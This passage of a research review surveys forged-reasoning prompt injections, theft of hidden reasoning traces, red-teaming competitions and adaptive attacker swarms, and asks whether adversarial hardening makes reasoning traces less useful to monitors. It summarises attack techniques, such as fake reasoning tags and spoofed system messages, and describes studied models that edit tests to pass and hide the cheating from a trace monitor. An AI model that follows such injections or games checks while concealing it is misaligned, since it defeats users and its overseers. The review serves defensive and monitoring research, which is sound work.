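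Another language model wrote the forgeries, and each was sent once, with no testing or revision. On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, ordinary attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against six OpenAI models. With forged reasoning, the rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two open-weight GPT-OSS models, and between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models. The unmodified attack succeeded 74% to 92% of the time against models from three Chinese companies.

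Agents were also vulnerable to forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to upload a file of secrets. The instructions alone succeeded 0–2% of the time against most models and 26% of the time against the weakest. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

### Why models accept it

Ye and colleagues propose role confusion as the explanation. A model's own reasoning has special authority because it guides what the model does next. If the model recognises its reasoning by its style and not by its tag (the label that marks where text came from), anyone who can copy that style can write text that carries the same authority.

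Two of their experiments support this explanation. In one, they gave the forgeries absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. These worked 60% of the time, and more sensible ones worked 63% of the time, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. In the other, they had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose with the same content, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On GPT-OSS-20B, smoothing out only the clipped, fragmentary sentences reduced it to 26%.

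They also examined four open-weight models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text placed inside different tags, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. In a sample conversation, the probe rated GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning. When they relabelled the whole conversation as user text, the rating was still 85%. Across the jailbreak tests, the probe's average rating was 79% for forged reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

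Role confusion may also explain the success of ordinary injections, which often imitate the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the researchers varied the text around a fixed command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because the surrounding text may have affected the agent's obedience in other ways.

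Models give their own reasoning a lot of authority. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the traces of three open-weight models, telling them, for example, to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The expected names appeared in over 99% of lists without the inserted sentences, but in only 7% to 44% with them. In a small case study, a model attributed the idea to the user when the sentence was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the sentence was in the trace. An outsider who plants text in a web page can't write directly into the trace, so these results suggest roughly what a perfect forgery could achieve.

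Outsiders without access to a model's reasoning traces have attacked it with a generic imitation of its reasoning. By making GPT-5.6 resist fake reasoning, OpenAI therefore protected it against outsiders as well as its internal attacker. GPT-Red may not have needed the traces to discover the attack either. It started from GPT-5.5's weights, so its own reasoning probably closely resembles that of the models it attacks.

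It is less clear what GPT-5.6 learned. Ye and colleagues expected further training to teach models to flag forged reasoning but not to tell where text comes from. If so, a new style of forgery might still work. In the football example, GPT-5.6 correctly located the planted text in the web content, but a model that had only memorised the pattern could have written the same thing. Probes might settle the question, but they need access to the model's internal activity, which only OpenAI has.

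The difference also matters for monitoring. A model that can't distinguish its own reasoning from a forgery can protect itself only by distrusting all text that sounds like reasoning, including its own. Ye and colleagues argue that such a model would no longer reliably act on its conclusions, so its trace would be a worse guide to its behaviour, but they didn't test this. A developer might not notice, because the trace could read exactly as before.

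### Imitating one model or any model

Access to traces could still help an attacker if the best forgery copies the particular model under attack. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. An agent had to summarise a business document that contained a planted task. The task was either to open a remote connection through which the attacker could read secrets, or to add a backdoor to a code repository.

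The researchers wrote the planted task as plain instructions, as reasoning taken from the target model, and as reasoning taken from the other model. They enclosed the text in fake reasoning tags and ran each version 50 times.

| Planted text | MiniMax, connection | MiniMax, backdoor | GLM, connection | GLM, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own reasoning | 42% | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| Other model's reasoning | 20% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
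| Plain instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MiniMax's own reasoning worked against it two to four times as often as GLM's did. This is the best available evidence that reading a target's trace helps an attacker write a better forgery, but it has two weaknesses. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that MiniMax's reasoning also contained its plan for the task, which may have been easier for it to follow. Each percentage also comes from 50 runs of a single text, so one text may have been better written than the other.

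The fake tags mattered more in this study than role confusion would suggest. Without them, the success rate of attacks that used MiniMax's own reasoning against it fell to 8% and 10%. Developers can strip such tags from web pages and documents, which should help but wouldn't stop every attack. The forgeries were also harder for users to notice. When the planted text was MiniMax's own reasoning in tags, its final answer didn't mention the injection in about 70% of runs, compared with 2% for plain instructions.

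An attacker can also write effective false reasoning without querying the target. *BRAINWASHEDLLM* (Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model whose weights the attacker controlled. The model was rewarded for reasoning about harmful requests at reasonable length without refusing or giving safety advice. Its reasoning was then placed at the start of the traces of four unseen models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. Given five attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of requests, within 16 percentage points of methods that query the target while developing the attack.

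The result comes from jailbreaks that require the attacker to write the beginning of the target's reasoning. An attacker can do this with a downloaded model, but Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues exclude models that hide their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o-series. Masking can't weaken the method where it applies, because an attacker who never sees the target's traces can't be misled by them. Image classifier researchers likewise bypassed masked gradients by computing attacks on a substitute model. Testers could use reasoning developed on other models to check whether an agent has become robust or has only learned to write unhelpful traces, provided they plant it somewhere an outsider could, such as a web page.

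### How well hidden the traces are

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full reasoning trace. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) noted that xAI's commercial interface for Grok also displayed reasoning, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hid it. If a company builds an agent on an open-weight model, outsiders can test injections on their own copy and read how it reasons about each one. They may lack the agent's exact instructions and tools, but otherwise they have the kind of feedback OpenAI reserves for its internal attacker.

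Hidden traces have leaked as well. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) exploited a flaw in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled encrypted copies of the traces. Its compatibility tests indicated that the flaw extended to traces from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the hardened GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Claude Fable 5's traces could not be read through weaker Claude models. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the providers had fixed this flaw by August 2026. The attack in *EchoCoT* gets a model to repeat its hidden reasoning.

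Two other studies produced less exact versions of a model's reasoning. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* used prompting to make open-weight Qwen3 models show reasoning similar to their internal traces. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to reconstruct plausible traces from a target's answers and, where available, its reasoning summaries.

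| Study | Target | How closely the text matched the hidden trace |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models | Length was close to the provider's count on most of 120 programming problems |
| Qu and colleagues | DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models | 31–66% of traces nearly word for word |
| Qu and colleagues | Five Gemini and Claude models | Many matched the reported length and the available summary |
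| *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* | Qwen3-14B | Overlap score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.12–0.13 for simple requests |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Overlap score of 53 out of 100, or 49 without summaries |

Qu and colleagues count a trace as recovered "nearly word for word" if the recovered text is within 10% of the real trace's length and at least 90% of the tokens match. They could check this for the open-weight models, whose real traces were available, but only the providers can check it for the commercial models. In one case, they recovered 33,463 tokens from a Gemini 2.5 trace that Google's interface reported as 32,948 tokens long. A recovered text of the right length could still contain errors, but so close a match in length is hard to explain if the models were inventing their reasoning.

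Reasoning traces can also contain data worth stealing. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 encrypted pieces of reasoning that developers had published, mostly without realising what was in them, and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. When Illendula and colleagues tried to get customer records out of three open-weight models, about a fifth of the successful runs exposed the data only in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made such exposure more likely. Their figures for injections don't show how often an attack would succeed, though, because an agent may repeat a planted instruction in its trace and then ignore it.

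How much a recovered trace helps depends on what the attacker wants. Even a reconstruction like Zhang and colleagues' may be good enough for imitating a model's style. To improve a failed injection, the attacker needs to know what the agent thought when it read that injection, and a reconstruction would only be a guess. A nearly word-for-word recovery could provide this, but it takes extra queries and depends on flaws that providers can fix. OpenAI's internal attacker therefore keeps an advantage in speed and reliability. But a developer shouldn't assume that outsiders have never read its model's reasoning, or that they need to read it to write a convincing imitation.

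## Attacks by independent teams

If hardening has made agents robust, attackers who took no part in the training and can't read the agents' reasoning should succeed less often than before. In two tests, attacks from outside OpenAI succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship, as against GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-Red's results are a poor guide to which models outsiders will find easiest to attack, and many earlier defences with reported attack success rates near zero failed once skilled outsiders tried to break them.

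### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

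| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model (against jailbreaks) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt (against jailbreaks) | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
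| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs or outputs | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs or outputs | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

These attacks need different kinds of access. The gradient attack on RPO requires the model's weights. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that proposes injections, receives a score for each one and updates its own weights. The search attacker has a language model rewrite promising injections, and against filters, it also sees the filter's confidence score. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants. Despite having limited information and feedback, they beat every defence they faced. Neither of the paper's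 two black-box access levels includes the defender's reasoning trace.

StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers are the defences closest to OpenAI's hardening because they change the model itself. Meta-SecAlign reported that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. One successful injection against StruQ was disguised as a system message saying that the output needed a validation word on its first line. Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks on these defences also imitated system prompts.

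A genetic search by He and colleagues had succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks against a Meta-SecAlign model, though it used a small attacker and the target struggled with ordinary tasks. Either the 2% or the 12.5% alone would have made Meta-SecAlign look like a fairly good defence.

These failures are weaker evidence against hardening on OpenAI's scale. Most of the 12 defences were small research projects, and the three that changed the model used training attacks prepared in advance. GPT-Red trained against many live defenders and used far more computing power. But GPT-5.6 also trained on injections that GPT-Red had written beforehand, so OpenAI's advantage over Meta-SecAlign may come mainly from training on stronger attacks that covered more strategies.

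MELON's failure is relevant to whether keeping reasoning traces secret protects agents. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. This works best if attackers don't know about the second run. But the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without using that information, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a line telling anyone summarising the text to ignore the instructions. Hiding the second run from attackers slowed them down a little but didn't make the agent safe.

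### Success after the first attempt

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the ICML 2026 conference, tests agents against an attacker that keeps trying, whereas a test with fixed attacks resembles an attacker who gives up after one attempt. In 21 scenarios, a language model attacked an agent, read its response and tried a different approach, for up to 15 rounds. Each round was a new conversation for the agent, so the attacker could learn from its failures, but earlier attempts couldn't make the agent suspicious. Someone who tests injections on their own account before attacking others has much the same advantage.

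Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. For GPT-5.4, the rate within 15 rounds was 11.1%. OpenAI's training already included automated attacks by then, and GPT-5.4 had resisted 99.8% of known injections in connected services on OpenAI's own test. Both results can be accurate, because known injections don't change in response to a failure.

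Jain and colleagues also used three different attackers, which together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. So even a strong internal attacker probably misses many weaknesses that another attacker of similar skill would find. The defenders had different weak points too. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar average attack success rates, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

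In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall means that successes cluster in particular scenarios, while others withstand a hundred attempts. A developer could therefore lower the hundred-attempt rate a lot by fixing the weak scenarios, even if the average rate per attempt is already low.

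### A public competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week competition, with a $40,000 prize pool, in which people tried to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. In one, the agent had to check a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email. The attacker tried to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

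An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't mention it to the user. The second condition lowered success rates considerably. The most robust models carried out the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, but met the conditions on their final message in only about a quarter to a half of those cases.

Every model sometimes failed. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did well. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, which was enough to break it in 13 of its 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and didn't level off.

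Participants knew more than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection, the exact action they had to trigger, and the agent's response to each attempt. But they had little or no access to the agents' reasoning. The organisers switched off reasoning for ten of the 13 models, so those models wrote no traces. This makes the competition a good test of attackers who can't read reasoning, but mostly against agents that couldn't reason about an injection before acting. Reasoning might have helped those agents resist. When Dziemian and colleagues later tried stored attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

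Fake chain-of-thought was the most successful of 27 strategies, working in 4.3% of attempts, though several others reached 4%. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel, worked almost unchanged in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit weaknesses in how models in general learn to follow instructions, rather than quirks of any one model.

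The researchers then tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken a robust model usually worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, emphasised this pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI added that a model's capability didn't reliably predict its robustness.

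This pattern makes collections of stored attacks an easier test than they look. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5, so a new model faces mostly attacks that had beaten weak models. A robust model would have to resist every stored attack from this competition, as GPT-5.6 did, but doing so is not very hard.

The competition's design also helps explain GPT-Red's large lead over people when OpenAI reran the scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 joined the competition only in the second wave, so people had less time to find its weaknesses than they had with the other models. They also had to divide their effort among 13 models whose names were hidden.

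### OpenAI's models since mid-2026

The best test of OpenAI's programme is whether trace-blind attackers do worse against models trained on GPT-Red's injections than against older ones. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studied injections that arrive in fragments the agent has to put together. An automated search tested candidate attacks on email, GitHub and Slack agents. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders its models' raw reasoning, so the search was almost certainly trace-blind.

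The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 67% of the time in email, 44% in GitHub and 37% in Slack. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the rates were 37%, 7% and 0%. GPT-5.1 predates the use of GPT-Red's precursors in training, and Luna is the member of the GPT-5.6 family that did worst on Gray Swan's newer human attacks. So even OpenAI's weakest hardened model was much more robust than the older one to a new kind of attack. However, the detailed rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each probably comes from only nine cases. Luna also differs from GPT-5.1 in ways unrelated to hardening.

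Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra's release in September, Gray Swan tested the model on 1,810 attacks that people had written in the first two of these rounds. OpenAI reported that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were stored attacks, so masking can't explain the drop.

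Hardening may not explain all of it either. OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and doesn't say how much the safeguards contributed. After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models. If Gray Swan did so again in 2026, OpenAI could have trained Astra on some of the attacks in the test, or on similar ones. The attackers also had no chance to adapt their attacks to Astra.

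The security company PromptArmor found a similar improvement with *FrontierBreach*, which hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. With five attempts, attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it chose both the tasks and the attacks, so its figures need independent confirmation. But that interest gives it no obvious reason to favour one OpenAI model over another.

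The table compares older and newer OpenAI models in each test.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Inject*, average of three settings | GPT-5.1: 49% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 15% |
| Gray Swan's human attacks, 15 attempts (from Anthropic) | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's human attacks, 15 attempts (from OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| PromptArmor, five attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |

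The second row is the exception, since training on the finished GPT-Red's attacks brought almost no gain there. PromptArmor's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are also unimpressive, at about the same level as Kimi K3 (31.4%). OpenAI has continued to use GPT-Red's approach for Astra, so something in the later training seems to have worked better. The company mentions new robustness training techniques but doesn't report what each contributed.

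GPT-Red's own results also rank the GPT-5.6 models in the wrong order. Its indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna is the most robust by this measure, but it did much worse than Sol against the human-written attacks in Anthropic's results.

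Masking could produce such a reversal if the smaller models' traces gave GPT-Red less useful information. More likely, the smaller models learned to recognise GPT-Red's typical injections without learning the general rule about whose instructions to follow. They might also have failed to carry out GPT-Red's more complicated instructions.

News coverage also puts GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injections at 97.13%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, attributes the number to a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI presents the result as a chart and describes it only as a substantial improvement. The same blog gives GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, which is lower than the 97.06% that OpenAI's earlier results imply for GPT-5.6 Luna. Either the test changed or the blog misread the chart. Even if the 97.13% figure were exact, it wouldn't be independent evidence,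 because it comes from one of OpenAI's internal tests.

There is less outside evidence on other companies' newest models. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against both Claude Fable 5.2 and the older Claude Opus 5, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, and 2.4% against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error were two to four percentage points, so the test shows a difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and the Claude models, but not between the two Gemini models.

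### A swarm of attackers, with and without the trace

Google DeepMind has tested Gemini 4 Argon with a much more persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent Gemini models resist more than 99% of stored attacks from Gray Swan's competition, and asks whether this means the problem is solved. The researchers aren't independent of Google, and several had worked on an earlier paper about defending Gemini. But they were trying to break the models, and they varied the attacker's access to the defender's reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic haven't reported doing.

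The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy. The agents test injections on the defender, post notes for each other and check a leaderboard of the best attempts so far. Each agent can run 20 tests per scenario, for a total of 320. The search stops as soon as one injection works.

In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. For example, an agent booking a chemistry tutor is told to log a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that follows an injection might still refuse an obviously dangerous action. Their test measures whether the model follows planted instructions at all, so it probably overstates how often an attacker could steal money or data. They also turned off Google's other protections.

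The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each attacker broke. The first three columns of results allow 150 tests per scenario, and the last allows all 320.

| Defender | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker, no trace | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker, with trace | Gemini 4 Argon attacker, no trace | Gemini 4 Argon attacker, no trace, 320 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 91 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 32 | 69 | 94 |
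| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 39 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 8 | 13 | 34 |

The trace helped the attacker against every model, and it helped more against the two most robust ones. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the weaker attacker broke eight scenarios with the trace and none without it. In a repeat of the test without the trace, it broke about one scenario in a hundred. These results support the idea that traces help an attacker more when nearly every attempt fails. In AutoRAN's jailbreak tests, where the attacker usually succeeded within a couple of tries, the trace added only a few percentage points.

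But using a stronger attacker model helped more than giving the attacker the trace. Without seeing any reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon broke more scenarios against every defender than Gemini 3.8 Flash did with the trace. So developers who test with an internal attacker that reads traces can still underestimate the risk from an outsider with a stronger model, particularly as better models become available to everyone. For now, though, the open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tried as attackers, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, broke Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 tests.

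A single success rate can mislead because it depends on how many tests the attacker gets. With 150 tests, the strongest attacker broke 97 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 66 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 320 tests, it broke 99 and 90. Most of the weaknesses were still there in the newer model but took longer to find. Gemini 4 Argon's improvement was more durable, since two thirds of the scenarios survived all 320 tests, though it is unknown how many would survive 1,000.

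An attacker can also improve by remembering what worked. In most of their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed list of strategies. When they instead started with an empty list and added each new successful strategy, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95 of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, up from 65 when the list stayed empty. GPT-Red could not learn from its earlier attempts in this way when OpenAI tested it on GPT-5.6, so its success rate of under 4% may be a poor guide to how often an attacker that can would succeed.

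These results come close to the four-way comparison that can distinguish repairing weaknesses from masking them. The weaker attacker's successes fell from 91 against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 8 against Gemini 4 Argon when it could read the trace, and from 89 to 0 when it couldn't. If the newer model had only learned to write unhelpful traces, the attacker without the trace would have done about as well as before. Google seems to have removed real weaknesses, or at least made them much harder for everyone to find.

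That is encouraging for hardening in general, but it doesn't answer the question about OpenAI's method. The two Gemini models differ in far more than their hardening, and Google hasn't said that it trains them against an attacker that reads their traces. Without such training, there is no particular reason for a model's traces to become unhelpful to an attacker. The same experiment on GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would be more informative. Only OpenAI could run the half that needs raw reasoning traces, but an outside team with enough computing power could run the other half now.

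## Whether hardening makes reasoning less informative

Hardening puts direct pressure on a defender's reasoning trace only if the defender earns credit for the test runs that the attacker reads. The algorithm OpenAI published for GPT-Red appears to give no credit for those runs. Weaker pressures remain, and experiments on small models show that a reward based only on a model's output can make its trace less informative. But none of these experiments involved training a model against an attacker that reads its trace, so they apply to hardening only by analogy.

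### Two ways to earn the reward

Suppose an attacker tries some drafts on the defender, reads the resulting test runs and then writes its final attack. Let d be the drafts, t the defender's test runs, x the final attack, and y everything the defender writes and does when it meets x. The reward R is 1 if the defender resists the attack and finishes the user's task, and 0 if it doesn't. The defender's expected reward is the average of R over all the ways this exchange could go:

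J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ]

The defender's weights, θ, affect J twice, because the same weights produce the test runs and the final run. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, called the gradient. If the attacker stays fixed during the adjustment, the gradient has two parts:

∇J = E[ R × ∇log π(y | x) ] + E[ R × ∇log π(t | d) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the defender responds to x with y, and ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make this response more likely. The first part reinforces final runs in which the defender won. The second part reinforces test runs that came before a win. A test run can affect the result only through the attack it leads to, so the second part rewards the defender for revealing less that the attacker can use.

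For example, suppose the defender's traces in test runs are revealing with probability p, and it resists 20% of the attacks written after a revealing trace and 60% of those written after an uninformative one. Its expected reward is then 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 − 0.4p. Training on both parts of the gradient would push p towards zero. If p started at 1, this could triple the defender's success rate, from 20% to 60%, without making it any better at resisting a given attack. This is masking, and it would deprive the developer's monitor of the same information as the attacker. Training on the first part alone would not create this pressure to lower p.

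Wallace and colleagues write that their algorithm discards all intermediate calls to the defender before it updates either model. If this means the test runs never enter the defender's update, the second part of the gradient is missing, and the defender trains as though each attack were a fixed text. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't state the defender's objective, and "discarded" could mean only that the test runs are left out of the conversation that contains the final attack. The inference is better supported for GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red supplied its attacks as ready-made training prompts.

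Self-RedTeam lacks the second part because Liu and colleagues deliberately hid the defender's trace from the attacker. OpenAI's post on Atlas gives too little detail to tell whether the defender gets credit for its test runs.

### Pressures that remain without test runs

Even if the defender gets no credit for its test runs, hardening could affect its trace in other ways. The best studied is feedback spillover, in which rewarding the output also changes the trace. The developer's choices could affect the trace too.

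One such choice is which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to keep. Wallace and colleagues use GPT-Red to measure progress as well as to generate attacks, but they don't say whether its success rate decides which checkpoint OpenAI releases. If it did, and GPT-Red could read traces during the test, a checkpoint with traces that didn't help the attacker would have an advantage. The pressure would be weak, because picking the best of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information, far less than thousands of training updates can convey. A developer could avoid this pressure by choosing checkpoints based on tests with attackers that can't read traces.

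Which weaknesses the developer repairs may matter more. Suppose an agent has 20 weaknesses, and its trace reveals ten of them when they are exploited. An attacker who reads the trace finds nine of those ten but only three of the others. After the developer repairs all twelve, the agent has eight weaknesses left and is safer. But a monitor that reads the trace is now less useful, even though no trace has changed, because it could catch only one of the remaining eight, where before it could catch half.

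Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a similar risk in their own work in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They fixed bugs in training tasks when a monitor reading the model's reasoning traces caught it exploiting them. Exploits that the model didn't mention remained available, and training could gradually reinforce them. The researchers called this pressure very small and had found no evidence that it had an effect.

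Small pressures could add up over several releases, particularly since OpenAI has used automated attacks to train each successive model. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning. The review concerns a mistake in which OpenAI let automated graders see the reasoning traces of models in training. Redwood roughly estimated that even if the traces had affected the grades in only 1% of the affected runs, the mistake could have put pressure on up to 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how training damages traces. Redwood still thought serious damage unlikely and considered spillover and inherited reasoning plausibly more important than the mistake itself.

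### Penalties on the trace

The clearest evidence that training can make a trace uninformative comes from penalising the trace directly. Baker and colleagues gave a model coding tasks that required making failing tests pass. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. GPT-4o tried to detect the cheating by reading only the model's trace.

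Without a penalty for triggering the monitor, the model cheated more as training went on and wrote in its reasoning that it was cheating. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy wrote more honest solutions and cheated less, but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero. In one typical case, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code in its reasoning, then edited a test so that it would always pass.

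Early in training, the penalised model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised copy and cheated no more often. When the researchers used the monitor to reject suspicious solutions, the penalised model's cheating began to get past it about a quarter of the way into training. They could see this only because they had a separate measure of cheating. A developer without one would have seen the monitor raise fewer and fewer alarms, as it would if the model were cheating less.

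Baker and colleagues trained against a monitor that read traces for an intention to cheat, and its verdict went straight into the reward. Training against an attacker that reads traces would penalise anything in them that helped it write a better injection, but only indirectly, through the success of its next attack. That signal is noisier, so the damage to the traces would probably take longer to appear. The damage could also be broader, because an attacker can learn to use information that no monitor's instructions mention.

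### Penalties on the output alone

After these results, OpenAI's researchers advised developers to supervise only the output, not the trace. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, showed that this can still make the trace less informative. They rewarded small models for solving a task and penalised them when their output, but not their trace, mentioned something they needed, or normally used, to solve it.

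| Model and task | Penalised in the output | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B must find an answer that appears only in the script that checks it | Mentioning the script or reading its code | Fewer mentions, though the model nearly always got the answer |
| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared |
| Qwen3-4B answers questions whose randomised answers appear only in a hint | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint |

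The first and third results are the most worrying because the models kept doing something that their traces had stopped mentioning. The second is harder to interpret because the model may have changed its method and reported the change accurately. The prompt had shown it another way to factor the derivative that doesn't require expanding it.

Drori and colleagues identify two causes. To see them, split the final run y into the trace c and the output o, so that the first part of the gradient becomes

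E[ R × ∇log π(c | x) ] + E[ R × ∇log π(o | c, x) ]

In parametric spillover, the second term changes the trace even though it concerns only the output. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may also leave it out of its reasoning. In conditional spillover, the first term changes the trace. A trace that doesn't mention the hint tends to lead to an answer that doesn't mention it either, so the trace gets credit for that answer. Standard training methods include nothing to prevent this. For example, the method used in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) gives every token in a run the same credit, whether it belongs to the trace or to the output.

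Each cause has a remedy. An arrangement called "mind and face" uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output, which removes parametric spillover because the two models don't share weights. Reward targeting removes conditional spillover by training the trace on the reward for solving the task but not on the output penalty.

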